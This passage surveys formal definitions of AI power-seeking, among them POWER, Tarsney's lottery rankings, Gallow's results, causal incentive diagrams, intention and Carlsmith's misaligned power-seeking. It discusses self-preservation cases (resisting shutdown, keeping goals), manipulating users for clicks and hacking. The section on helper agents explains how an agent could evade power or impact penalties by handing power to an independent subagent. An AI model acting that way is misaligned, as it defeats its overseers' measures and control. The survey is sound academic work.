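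In their Bit Universe model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent that doesn't care about a region will burn all of the region's bits, or all but one, as long as the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits. Thorstad objects that the claim that agents will pursue power doesn't specify how much they will pursue. The Bit Universe does give an amount, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares get it by assuming that there is always something else worth spending the energy on.

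An agent may burn bits even in a region it cares about. In another of their examples, region A holds a 1, regions B and C each hold a 0, and the weights are 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. If the agent burns the bit in A to get a 1 in B, the total is 3. If it burns the bit in C instead, the total is 4, because A keeps its 1. So the agent burns the bit in C, although it cares about C more than about A, because a 0 has no value to it except as a resource.

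The agent's energy and its POWER can move in opposite directions. In a smaller Bit Universe, regions H and A hold one bit each, both 0. The agent burns H's bit and then uses the energy to set A's bit to 1. It can stop at any point, so at γ = 1 its POWER is again n/(n + 1), where n is the number of outcomes it could settle in. In one version, every combination of bits and energy has its own uniform random reward, while in the other, rewards depend only on A's bit.

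| Stage | Energy | POWER, all combinations rewarded | POWER, only A's bit rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits intact | 0 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| H's bit burned | 1 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| A's bit set to 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the first version, the agent loses POWER by gaining energy, because some goals require H's bit to stay intact and the agent can never restore it. In the second version, gaining energy leaves the agent's POWER unchanged, because the agent could have burned H's bit at any time. If someone else were about to destroy H's bit, waiting would leave the agent with a POWER of 2/3, and burning the bit first would count as seeking more POWER.

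When an agent gains resources and then gives them up, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model records what the agent took and what it spent, and the agent's goal explains why it did so. Someone must first decide what counts as a resource. POWER needs no list of resources, so it also covers advantages nobody thought to list, but it counts something as a gain only if the agent can now achieve more than it could otherwise have achieved.

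In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent also gives up resources through trade, as long as trade brings in more than seizing resources would. They acknowledge that the model is simple. It assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy and stands outside the world it acts on, and they doubt that it reveals much about what particular algorithms with limited abilities would do.

### Helper agents

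An agent can also give up power, or never acquire it, while something it built holds power instead. Stuart Armstrong raised this problem in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, one of a series of posts about penalties, such as attainable utility preservation, that are based only on what the agent itself could achieve. He argues that in many circumstances an agent could build a second agent that becomes very powerful and pursues the first one's goal, while the first one's measured power stays about the same.

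Measuring only the clown's own POWER can miss resources he gives away to further his goal. Suppose he wants a circus, and he gives the stolen money to an accomplice who wants the same circus and will not take orders from him. His POWER drops to 1/2, as if he had burned the money, but the circus still opens. He can avoid even a temporary rise in POWER if the accomplice does the stealing. He could then count as not seeking power under all five rules for a trajectory, if they consider only his own POWER.

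If the accomplice did take orders, the measure would work, because the clown could have the money put to any of its three uses and his POWER would still be 3/4. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about penalties, that if the agent controls its helper, the helper's actions are in effect the agent's own. The problem arises when the helper acts independently, because POWER averages over many goals and a helper that wants a circus is no use to a clown who wants something else. One could reply that the measure is correct and the clown has given up power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, but that wouldn't help anyone who wanted to prevent the circus.

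Naiff and Goel call a measure "indexical" if it depends on what the agent itself can do. They report that an agent can use a helper to get around indexical penalties for gaining ability, but not those for losing it. An agent that only has to avoid acquiring new abilities can leave them with a helper, but this doesn't help an agent that has to keep the abilities it already has.

Turner replied to Armstrong that the agent can make the formal measure of its power "stop tracking the actual powers" it can exert over the world. He called this the main open problem in impact measurement. He was hopeful, though, because he thought researchers should be able to define an agent's own power cleanly. On this view, the problem comes from a design choice, not from the difficulty of telling a machine what people value.

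Two changes to the measure would detect the plan, but both have drawbacks. The first is to measure how well the clown is likely to achieve his actual goal, since his prospects improve once the accomplice has the money. But this no longer measures power over a wide range of goals, and it requires knowing what he wants. The second is to measure the two men together, because their joint options haven't shrunk. But someone would have to decide who belongs to the group, and the measure would still leave out a helper nobody knows about.

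A third possibility is to measure changes in the world instead of abilities. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track a very large number of facts, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, and to penalise the agent if they differ from what they would otherwise have been. A powerful helper would presumably change many of these facts, whoever controlled it, but so would a harmless act with large effects, such as publishing a useful discovery. The proposal therefore measures impact rather than power.

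Designers can also change the agent's incentives instead of the measure. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) considers an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a sub-agent. One kind of sub-agent halts production when the main agent sends a stop signal, and the other keeps building cars regardless. One version of the main agent is indifferent to building the unstoppable kind, while a modified version avoids it. This approach addresses whether people can still stop the sub-agent, and it doesn't require calculating anyone's power. A general guarantee is harder, and *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes the problem of defining and proving safety properties for creating and controlling sub-agents as still largely open.

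## Ranking situations by power without assigning amounts

POWER assigns a number to a situation, but the number depends on a goal distribution that someone has to choose. Tarsney instead uses comparative definitions, which assume very little about the agent's goals but leave many pairs of situations unranked.

### Lotteries on a triangle

Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent's available set consists of the lotteries it can get by following different strategies in a decision tree. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney's definitions differ in what counts as a wider range.

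With three outcomes, an available set is a region of a triangle. Suppose a standby passenger will end up in Athens, Berlin or Cairo, and each corner of the triangle represents certainty of reaching one city. The midpoint of a side represents an even chance of two cities, and the centre represents an equal chance of all three. A ticket valid only for Athens makes only one lottery available, the Athens corner. A ticket valid for Athens or Berlin makes both corners available, along with every point on the side between them, because the passenger can let a biased coin decide. Since agents can randomise like this, an available set has no holes or dents.

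### Random goals

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with what he calls a random agent. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment of utilities is.
- No region of possible utility functions has probability zero.
- The agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals to speak of.

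If two options tie, the agent picks one at random. The utilities need not be uniform or independent, although they were in most of the worked examples of POWER.

A ranking of situations is weakly instrumentally convergent if a random agent choosing between two ranked options is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. In each case, the stated likelihood must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

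Tarsney proves results about four rankings.

| Ranking | The more powerful option's available set | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains the other set and something more | strict |
| Interiority | surrounds the other set on every side | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains a relabelled copy of the other set and something more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | surrounds a relabelled copy of the other set on every side | strict |

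### Inclusion and interiority

The flexible ticket, which is valid for Athens or Berlin, gives more power by inclusion than the ticket for Athens alone, because the side of the triangle between Athens and Berlin contains the Athens corner. A passenger who prefers Berlin takes the flexible ticket, while one who prefers Athens can get there with either ticket and tosses a coin. If a random agent is equally likely to prefer either city and is never indifferent between them, it takes the flexible ticket with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

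Proposition 1 generalises this. The larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so every goal either favours the larger set or ties. Some goals must strictly favour it. To see why, take a lottery that only the larger set contains. Since the smaller set is convex, a straight line separates it from this lottery. Lotteries with equal expected utility also lie along straight lines, so some utility function increases across the dividing line and gives the extra lottery a higher expected utility than anything in the smaller set. If the gap is δ, changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 doesn't close it. A region of utility functions therefore strictly favours the larger set, and by the second condition that region has a positive probability. If goals that strictly favour the larger set have total probability q, the agent takes it with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than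 1/2.

Interiority is more demanding. Suppose a standard passenger can name one of three cities and has a 0.6 chance of being sent there, with a 0.2 chance of each of the other two. A gold card changes these chances to 0.8 and 0.1. Each passenger's available lotteries form a triangle, and the gold triangle surrounds the standard one with a gap on every side. By Proposition 2, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the surrounding set. The agent can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and because of the gap, the new lottery is still in the larger set.

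Economists have studied similar rankings. In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster (2010) says that one set of opportunities offers more freedom than another if, for each preference ordering the person might have, the first set contains an option better than every option in the second.

### Is the value of power trivial?

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions make "power is useful" a tautology. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is always worth having. Free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are also always worth having, but nobody infers from this that superintelligent machines will dance the Macarena.

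Tarsney points out that inclusion and interiority, unlike Gallow's definition, do not depend on an agent's ends. He accepts that his first two propositions are elementary but gives two reasons to take an interest in them.

The first is that agents will pay for power. Scale a passenger's utilities so that her favourite city is worth 1, her least favourite 0 and the other one m. A gold card raises her expected utility from 0.6 + 0.2m to 0.8 + 0.1m. Suppose that trying to get the card carries a risk p of ending up in her least favourite city for certain. She will try if

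p < (0.2 − 0.1m)/(0.8 + 0.1m)

The right-hand side falls from 1/4 when m = 0 to 1/9 when m = 1, so every passenger accepts any risk below 1/9. Inclusion does not guarantee that every passenger will accept some risk, because someone whose favourite city is Athens would not accept any risk to exchange her Athens ticket for the flexible one.

The second reason is that the two rankings cover several of the goals on the usual lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have had that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion, and normally more. Free information never shrinks the available set, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing capacity may expand the set in every direction, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

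This is only a partial answer to Gallow. A free candle also expands the set of available options, because its owner can choose not to use it. Money differs from candles in how much most agents would give up for it, which a ranking does not measure.

Gallow also doubts that a longer list of options is always worth having, because it takes more time to think through and can make other people resentful. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. This resembles Thorstad's point about robbing a bank. Tarsney's framework treats such drawbacks as part of the outcomes, and once the modeller includes them, the richer option's set usually no longer contains the other option's set. Tarsney agrees that real options almost always involve trade-offs and that inclusion and interiority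 will rarely, if ever, hold exactly.

### Relabelling the outcomes

The flexible ticket, for Athens or Berlin, seems to give more power than the ticket for Cairo, but neither inclusion nor interiority can compare them, because the Cairo corner is not on the side of the triangle between Athens and Berlin. Permuted inclusion ranks the flexible ticket higher. Swapping the labels "Cairo" and "Athens" moves the Cairo corner onto that side, so the flexible ticket's set contains a copy of the Cairo ticket's set. Ignoring ties, the passenger prefers the flexible ticket unless Cairo is her favourite city, which has a probability of 1/3.

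Proposition 6.9 in Turner and colleagues' paper is a close parallel. It compares two actions in an MDP. If the options available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, and the second leaves the agent no way back to its present state, then the first action seeks at least as much POWER as the second for most goal distributions.

Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent (Proposition 3). Swapping utilities doesn't change their probability, so a random agent is as likely to prefer a set to its relabelled copy as the other way round. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. The agent is therefore at least as likely to choose the option that contains the copy.

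But an example from Tarsney shows that it need not be more likely to. Here cities replace his numbered outcomes. The passenger can go up, which leads to a single lottery, or down, which leads to a choice between two lotteries.

| Lottery | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping Athens and Berlin turns the lottery at Up into the first choice at Down. Down also offers a second choice, so it gives strictly more power by permuted inclusion. But every lottery gives Cairo the same probability, so the decision depends only on the other two cities. A passenger who prefers Athens goes up, and one who prefers Berlin goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so a random passenger goes down exactly half the time. The second choice at Down doesn't change this, because it is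 useful only to passengers who would have gone there anyway.

A graded measure does reflect the difference. With independent uniform utilities, the average optimal value is 0.5 at Up and 0.528 at Down. So an option can have a higher average value across goals without being better for most of them.

Permuted interiority excludes this example because Down's set would have to surround the copy of Up's lottery, so it would also need lotteries that change the probability of Cairo. Some passengers who slightly prefer Athens to Berlin, but care more about Cairo, would then also go down. Tarsney's proof of Proposition 4 relies on agents like these to bring the probability above one half. They slightly prefer a set to its copy, but the extra lotteries around the copy are enough to change their choice.

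### Options that no convergent ranking can order

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no convergent ranking can rank every pair of situations. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and three are enough to show the idea.

A veto ticket lets a passenger rule out one city and gives her an even chance of each of the other two. A boost ticket lets her raise one city's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. On the big triangle, the tickets' available sets are two smaller triangles pointing in opposite directions, and the corners of each lie outside the other.

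| Utilities of the three cities | Best with the veto | Best with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while a hard-to-please agent mainly wants a better chance of the best one. A distribution can make nearly all agents easy to please, or nearly all hard to please, and still meet Tarsney's three conditions if it leaves a small probability for every other kind of goal. A ranking that covers every pair must put the boost at least as high as the veto, in which case the mostly easy-to-please distribution is a counterexample, or the veto at least as high as the boost, in which case the mostly hard-to-please distribution is.

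Numerical measures have the same problem, since some agents choose the option with the lower score. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes and averages these probabilities. The veto ticket scores 0.6875 and the boost ticket 0.65, but hard-to-please passengers still choose the boost. The average optimal value has this problem too. With independent uniform utilities, it is 0.625 for the veto and 0.6 for the boost, and a random agent chooses the veto two times in three. If everyone is hard to please, it is 0.5 for the veto and 0.6 for the boost, and everyone chooses the boost.

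The result explains why POWER needs a goal distribution. A definition of power based on first principles alone must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict which option agents will tend to choose.

### Near-absolute power

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The available set is then the whole triangle, which contains every other set, so inclusion and permuted inclusion rank absolute power above every situation with a smaller set. The two interior rankings put it above every situation in which the agent cannot rule out any outcome with certainty. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents agree here, because absolute power gives each its favourite outcome.

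No real agent will have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power will be nearly as attractive. Suppose a passenger can choose any of three cities and has a 0.98 probability of going there, with a 0.01 probability of going to each of the other two. If her favourite city is Cairo, she loses at most 0.02 in scaled utility by accepting this choice instead of a Cairo ticket.

Tarsney adds that the probability of choosing an option also changes continuously with its available set, except when there are ties. With uniform utilities, a random passenger prefers absolute power to the Cairo ticket two times in three and otherwise tosses a coin, so she chooses absolute power with probability 5/6. With nearly absolute power, passengers who like Cairo best no longer face a tie and all take the ticket, which lowers the probability to about 2/3. The gap is smaller when there are many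 outcomes, because ties are rarer. With 100 possible cities, Cairo would be the passenger's favourite only 1% of the time.

Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals lack such power and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

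### Gallow's own results

Gallow gets more definite answers by making stronger assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a value to each way the world could turn out. These values are random and independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it. Hard-to-please and easy-to-please versions of Sia are then equally likely. These assumptions are enough to rank the two tickets above, since Sia would choose the veto at least half the time.

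Gallow also describes outcomes in more detail. In what he calls a grand-world decision, each outcome includes the act that led to it, so two acts never lead to the same outcome. He thinks this is the right model for predicting behaviour, because if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, one shouldn't assume that she is willing to take time off to disempower humanity. Tarsney leaves preferences about an agent's own actions for later work, but notes that they would rule out absolute convergence, because an agent might have a strong aversion to any particular act.

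Grand worlds also rule out most of Tarsney's rankings. Inclusion can't rank two acts because they no longer have any lotteries in common. The two interior rankings can't either, because a set that leaves out some outcomes altogether has no interior, like a side of the triangle. Only permuted inclusion remains, and it guarantees only weak convergence.

Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, including seizing resources and leaving them alone. With three or more acts and normally distributed values, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome for certain, another to either of two with equal probability, and a third to any of four with equal probability. Their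 scores are 1, 0.71 and 0.5, and Sia chooses them about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time. An act with many possible outcomes averages over many random values, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst.

Sia is also biased towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for ten days. A version of Sia that commits to a plan in advance has ten plans, nine of which begin with waiting. A version that decides day by day compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. In this simple case, each version waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

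The last bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first change her desires to guarantee that she chooses a. If she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires is like holding the flexible ticket instead of the Athens one, and she keeps them with probability 3/4. If she also cares about whether her desires have changed, there are three outcomes, two of which require keeping them, so the probability is 2/3 if all three are equally likely to be the best. Gallow expects the same mechanism to apply in many other decisions, though not all. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the stronger view that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

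Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. For survival, he gives the example of a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same decision again each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia who commits to a plan is much more likely to risk her life for the possibility of more choices than to stop.

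### Choice narrows the set and chance can widen it

Every lottery available after a choice was available before it, so an agent's choices can preserve or narrow its available set but never widen it.

If the theft is certain to succeed, the clown's evening can end in a quiet night, riches or ashes. At first the whole triangle is available to him. Stealing the money leaves the side between riches and ashes, and burning it leaves only the ashes corner. Stealing gives him more power than staying at home by permuted inclusion. Keeping the money and burning it give him equal power, since each leads to a single outcome. If he could use the money for either of two ways of life, keeping it would give him more power than burning it.

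With that extra detail, the ranking and POWER give the same result for each step. But a ranking has no amounts, so it doesn't show whether the clown gained more by stealing, relative to staying at home, than he lost by burning the money, relative to keeping it. This means nobody can add up the steps to judge the evening as a whole.

An agent can't expect to gain by waiting for the result of a chance event. Suppose a passenger has an even chance of getting a gold card and will name her city after she hears the result. Beforehand, she can give any city a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each. If she gets the card, the range of probabilities she can choose from widens on every side, to 0.8 and 0.1. If she doesn't, it narrows to 0.6 and 0.2. For every goal, the value of her position beforehand is the average of its values after the two results.

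Economists have used the same construction. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) studies menus of lotteries. It treats a gamble between two menus as a new menu, formed by mixing each lottery in one with each lottery in the other. Nehring (1999) studies chance events that lead to different sets of opportunities and gives a formal condition for preferring "more opportunities in expectation".

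Some changes in power that involve chance also don't show up in the rankings. If the theft succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to prison, a clown who has begun it can choose a 0.7 chance of riches, a 0.7 chance of ashes, or a mixture of the two. Once he has the money, he can have either riches or ashes for certain. Most people would say that his power has increased, and with uniform utilities his average optimal value rises from 0.617 to 0.667. But this is not an increase under any of the four rankings, because his earlier lotteries involve three outcomes and his later ones only two, and no relabelling can fit three outcomes into two.

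### Preference for flexibility

The average of optimal values has an older relative in economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a set of options now and will pick one of them later. The person never prefers a set to a larger one that contains it, and may prefer two sets combined to either alone. Kreps shows that such a person acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes. Under his conditions, the value of a menu x is

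V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

The sum is over possible future tastes s, and the maximum is over the options b on the menu. For example, a diner may want either fish or chicken, and she gives the dish she prefers a value of 1 and the other 0. A menu with one of the dishes has V = 1, and a menu with both has V = 2. If she knew she would want fish, adding chicken would be worth nothing to her.

POWER has the same form, an average over goals of the best the agent could do for each. In Kreps's model, the chooser is uncertain about her own future tastes, whereas POWER usually represents an observer's ignorance about an agent that may know exactly what it wants. The diner can rank every pair of menus because she gives her possible tastes one fixed set of weights. Tarsney's rankings have to hold for many sets of weights at once, so they leave some pairs unranked.

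Even a complete ranking may not determine amounts. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses among menus of up to three dishes and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. One set of possible tastes gives menus of one, two and three dishes the values 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 3, 5 and 6. Both fit the ranking, but the second dish adds as much value as the third under one set and twice as much under the other. Asking the person to rank menus of lotteries can show which set of tastes is right, but not how probable each taste is, because doubling a taste's utilities and halving its probability leaves every ranking unchanged. Users of POWER avoid the problem by fixing the scale of rewards and the goal distribution in advance.

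Dekel and colleagues also drop Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse, since people sometimes limit their options to avoid temptation. A clown who expects to gamble the stolen money away might burn it to remove the temptation. Tarsney's agents never have this motive, because he assumes they are certain to keep the same utilities and go on maximising them.

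## Yes-or-no definitions and thresholds

Anyone who acts on a definition of power-seeking eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to switch an agent off or certify it. A ranking can show which of two situations gives the agent more power, but not which decision to make. One way to get a verdict is to build it into the definition, so that an agent either counts as power-seeking or doesn't.

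People can also tell in advance what a yes-or-no rule forbids. If a company bans agents from copying themselves to other machines, anyone can check a plan against the ban before carrying it out. A ban on gaining "too much" POWER can't be applied until someone specifies a goal distribution, a discount rate and a threshold. Two auditors who disagree about all three can still agree that an agent disabled its off-switch.

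Some of the properties that matter have no degrees. In a deterministic world, for example, an agent either can or can't reach a given state. An agent that never resists shutdown also differs importantly from one that resists once in a thousand times, because its owners can do without a second safeguard only if it never resists.

Several researchers have proposed yes-or-no definitions, which variously apply to a state, a variable, an outcome or a whole AI system.

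### Instrumental convergence downstream of a state

The fifth version of the paper by Turner and colleagues defines when instrumental convergence "exists downstream of" a state. Starting from that state, the agent follows some path to a point where it has at least two possible next states. Let F be the set of trajectories that follow the path and then go to the first of these, and F′ the set of those that go to the second. Instrumental convergence exists downstream of the starting state if, for some such path, some pair of next states and some discount rate,

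μ(F, γ) > μ(F′, γ)

Here μ is the probability, over the goal distribution, that the optimal trajectory is in the set.

For example, an agent at a fork can enter either a terminal state or a room that leads to two other terminal states. With uniform random rewards, entering the room is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, where γ is the discount rate. This is more than one half whenever γ is above 0, so instrumental convergence exists downstream of the fork. It doesn't exist downstream of Start, where the agent chooses between candy, chocolate and a hug, because each is optimal with probability 1/3 at every discount rate.

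Theorem 14 gives an equivalent test for when the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Instrumental convergence exists downstream of a state if and only if the probability that some trajectory from that state is optimal changes with γ. An agent with γ close to 0 cares almost entirely about the next reward, so each next state is about equally likely to be the best. If one is more likely than another at a higher γ, the probabilities must have changed as γ increased. Conversely, if the probabilities start out about equal and then change, one next state must become more likely than another. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't exist where no goal's best plan can change with γ, and it never exists at γ = 0.

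This is a property of a state, given an environment and a goal distribution, not of an agent's conduct, and it has no degrees. If a farsighted agent chooses between a room with 99 terminal states and a single terminal state, the room is best for 99 per cent of goals. If it chooses between rooms with 100 and 99 terminal states, the larger room is best for 50.3 per cent, but the result is "yes" in both cases.

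The favoured action is not always the one that seeks more POWER. In the hotel example, going straight to the airport is best for two thirds of a farsighted traveller's possible goals, even though the hotel has more POWER.

Turner and colleagues were surprised to find that the verdict can also depend on the goal distribution. The delivery robot's Dock shows how. The robot leaves if a mixture of the Road's and the Depot's rewards, with weights 1 − γ and γ, is greater than the Dock's reward. With uniform rewards, leaving is best with probability 1/2 at every γ, so instrumental convergence doesn't exist there. Now suppose that high rewards are more common, so that a reward falls below x with probability x² instead of x. Waiting is then best with probability

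1/2 + γ(1 − γ)/9

which is 0.528 at γ = 0.5, and the verdict changes to "yes". A definition without degrees can therefore still depend on an assumption about amounts.

### Incentives to control a variable

Another approach starts from a known objective, so it needs no goal distribution. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. Arrows in these diagrams show which variables directly affect which others. One variable is the agent's decision, D, and one or more represent its utility, U. They ask whether the agent could use D to control some variable X as a means to utility.

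Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

posts → opinions → clicks

An instrumental control incentive exists on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

The left side keeps the agent's actual decision but gives X the value it would have had under another decision, d. If this changes the expected utility, the decision's effect on X matters to the agent.

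By Theorem 18, an incentive on X is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from D to U that passes through X.

| Variable | Can the posts affect it? | Can it affect the reward? | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's original opinions | no | yes | no |
| System's model of those opinions | no | yes | no |
| User's opinions after reading the posts | yes | yes | yes |
| Clicks | yes | yes | yes |

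The first row shows why the test needs both halves. The system would do better if it could choose the user's original opinions, but no post can change what those opinions were. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an older definition for counting things that an agent cannot feasibly achieve.

To remove the incentive to manipulate opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. The user's later opinions then no longer affect the reward, which removes the causal path through them. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, as its designers want. They add that the predictions must be about the original user. If the model's predictions reflect how earlier posts changed the user's opinions, manipulation could again increase the reward.

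The test is more informative when it finds no path. The incentive is then exactly zero for any numerical values assigned to the arrows, so a designer can rule it out without measuring anything. Finding a path shows only that some set of values would produce an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strengths of incentives, and that the designer must know the causal relationships.

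An instrumental control incentive is a property of a variable in a decision problem, and the variable need not represent power. For example, a delivery robot has an instrumental control incentive on the location of its parcels. The definition tests for power-seeking only when someone chooses a variable that represents power, such as the state of the off-switch or the balance of a bank account.

It also ignores whether controlling the variable helps the agent. Suppose that a polarising post always makes a user angry, a calm post never does, and two users respond with these numbers of clicks:

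| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post, user calm | 5 | 4 |
| Calm post, user angry | 9 | 3 |
| Polarising post, user calm | 3 | 8 |
| Polarising post, user angry | 8 | 7 |

The system does best by showing both users the polarising post, which gets 8 clicks instead of 5 from the first user and 7 instead of 4 from the second. If the first user stayed calm after seeing it, their clicks would drop from 8 to 3. If the second user stayed calm, theirs would rise from 7 to 8. Since expected utility changes in both cases, there is an instrumental control incentive on both users' anger. But the first user's anger increases clicks, while the second user's anger is a side effect that reduces them.

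### Outcomes that an agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate these two cases with a definition of intention. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be at least as good for it when also guaranteed to cause that outcome. If the first user were guaranteed to be angry, the calm post would be worth 9 clicks, more than the 8 from the post the system chose, so the system intends the anger. With the same guarantee for the second user, the calm post would be worth only 3 clicks, compared with 7 for the chosen post, so that anger is a side effect.

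In one of their own examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen without its help. By the same reasoning, a clown who steals money in order to burn it clearly intends to get the money, even though he keeps none of it. He would not need to steal the money if he were certain to receive it anyway.

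Two complications make the full definition longer. An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. An agent may also intend an outcome only in some circumstances. Ward and colleagues therefore consider a set of outcomes Y, each in a set of circumstances, and require that

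E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as it would be under π]

where π is the agent's policy and π̂ is an alternative. The outcomes in Y are fixed only in the chosen circumstances. Neither Y nor any set of circumstances may contain more than it needs for the inequality to hold. This keeps out side effects, such as the newsletter that Alice receives after her donation.

The graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive, a path from D through X to U. An agent can intend an outcome of X only if the diagram has such a path, and for any diagram that has one, Ward and colleagues can construct a case in which the agent does intend an outcome of X. The two concepts still differ within a diagram, as the second user's anger shows.

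Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its policy. For example, an observer who suspects that a robot resists shutdown in order to finish making coffee can ensure that nobody will switch it off and see whether it stops resisting. The two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every such intervention and changes its policy only when the new one does strictly better.

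They apply this test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, normally at the far end of the level. One trained agent kept running to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and stopped heading for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

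The test can also give false positives. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because fixing that outcome changed its behaviour. More likely, the extra sentence made the request sound more dangerous. Any change of policy counts in full under this definition, so an observer has to make sure the intervention fixes the outcome and does nothing else.

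### Misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, classifies whole AI systems. He calls behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". Misaligned power-seeking consists of active efforts to gain and maintain power that meet both conditions. He then defines two kinds of system:

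- A system is fully PS-aligned if no input that is physically possible in our universe would lead it to engage in misaligned power-seeking.
- A system is practically PS-aligned if none of the inputs that it will actually receive leads it to do so.

"PS" stands for power-seeking, and an input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Rewriting the system's internal parameters doesn't count as an input, much as brain surgery that made a soldier disloyal wouldn't show that he had been disloyal before.

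Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, A and B. The first and last rows of this table are additions to his example.

| What the system does | Unintended? | Due to its objectives? | Seeks power? | Misaligned power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off town B because a sensor is broken | yes | no | no | no |
| Cuts off town B because its objectives favour town A in storms | yes | yes | no | no |
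| Hacks into other computers to plan town A's supply | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Resists engineers who try to remove it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Takes over computers that its designers told it to take over | no | no | yes | no |

The last row shows how much depends on what the designers intended. The system may gain more power in that case than by hacking, but it does so on instructions. Carlsmith admits that "intended" is vague. He counts a power grab as unintended even if the designer thought it likely and deployed the system anyway, but he says that this choice "isn't particularly principled". He also has no rigorous method for deciding when a system's objectives are to blame, and doubts that this will always be easy to tell.

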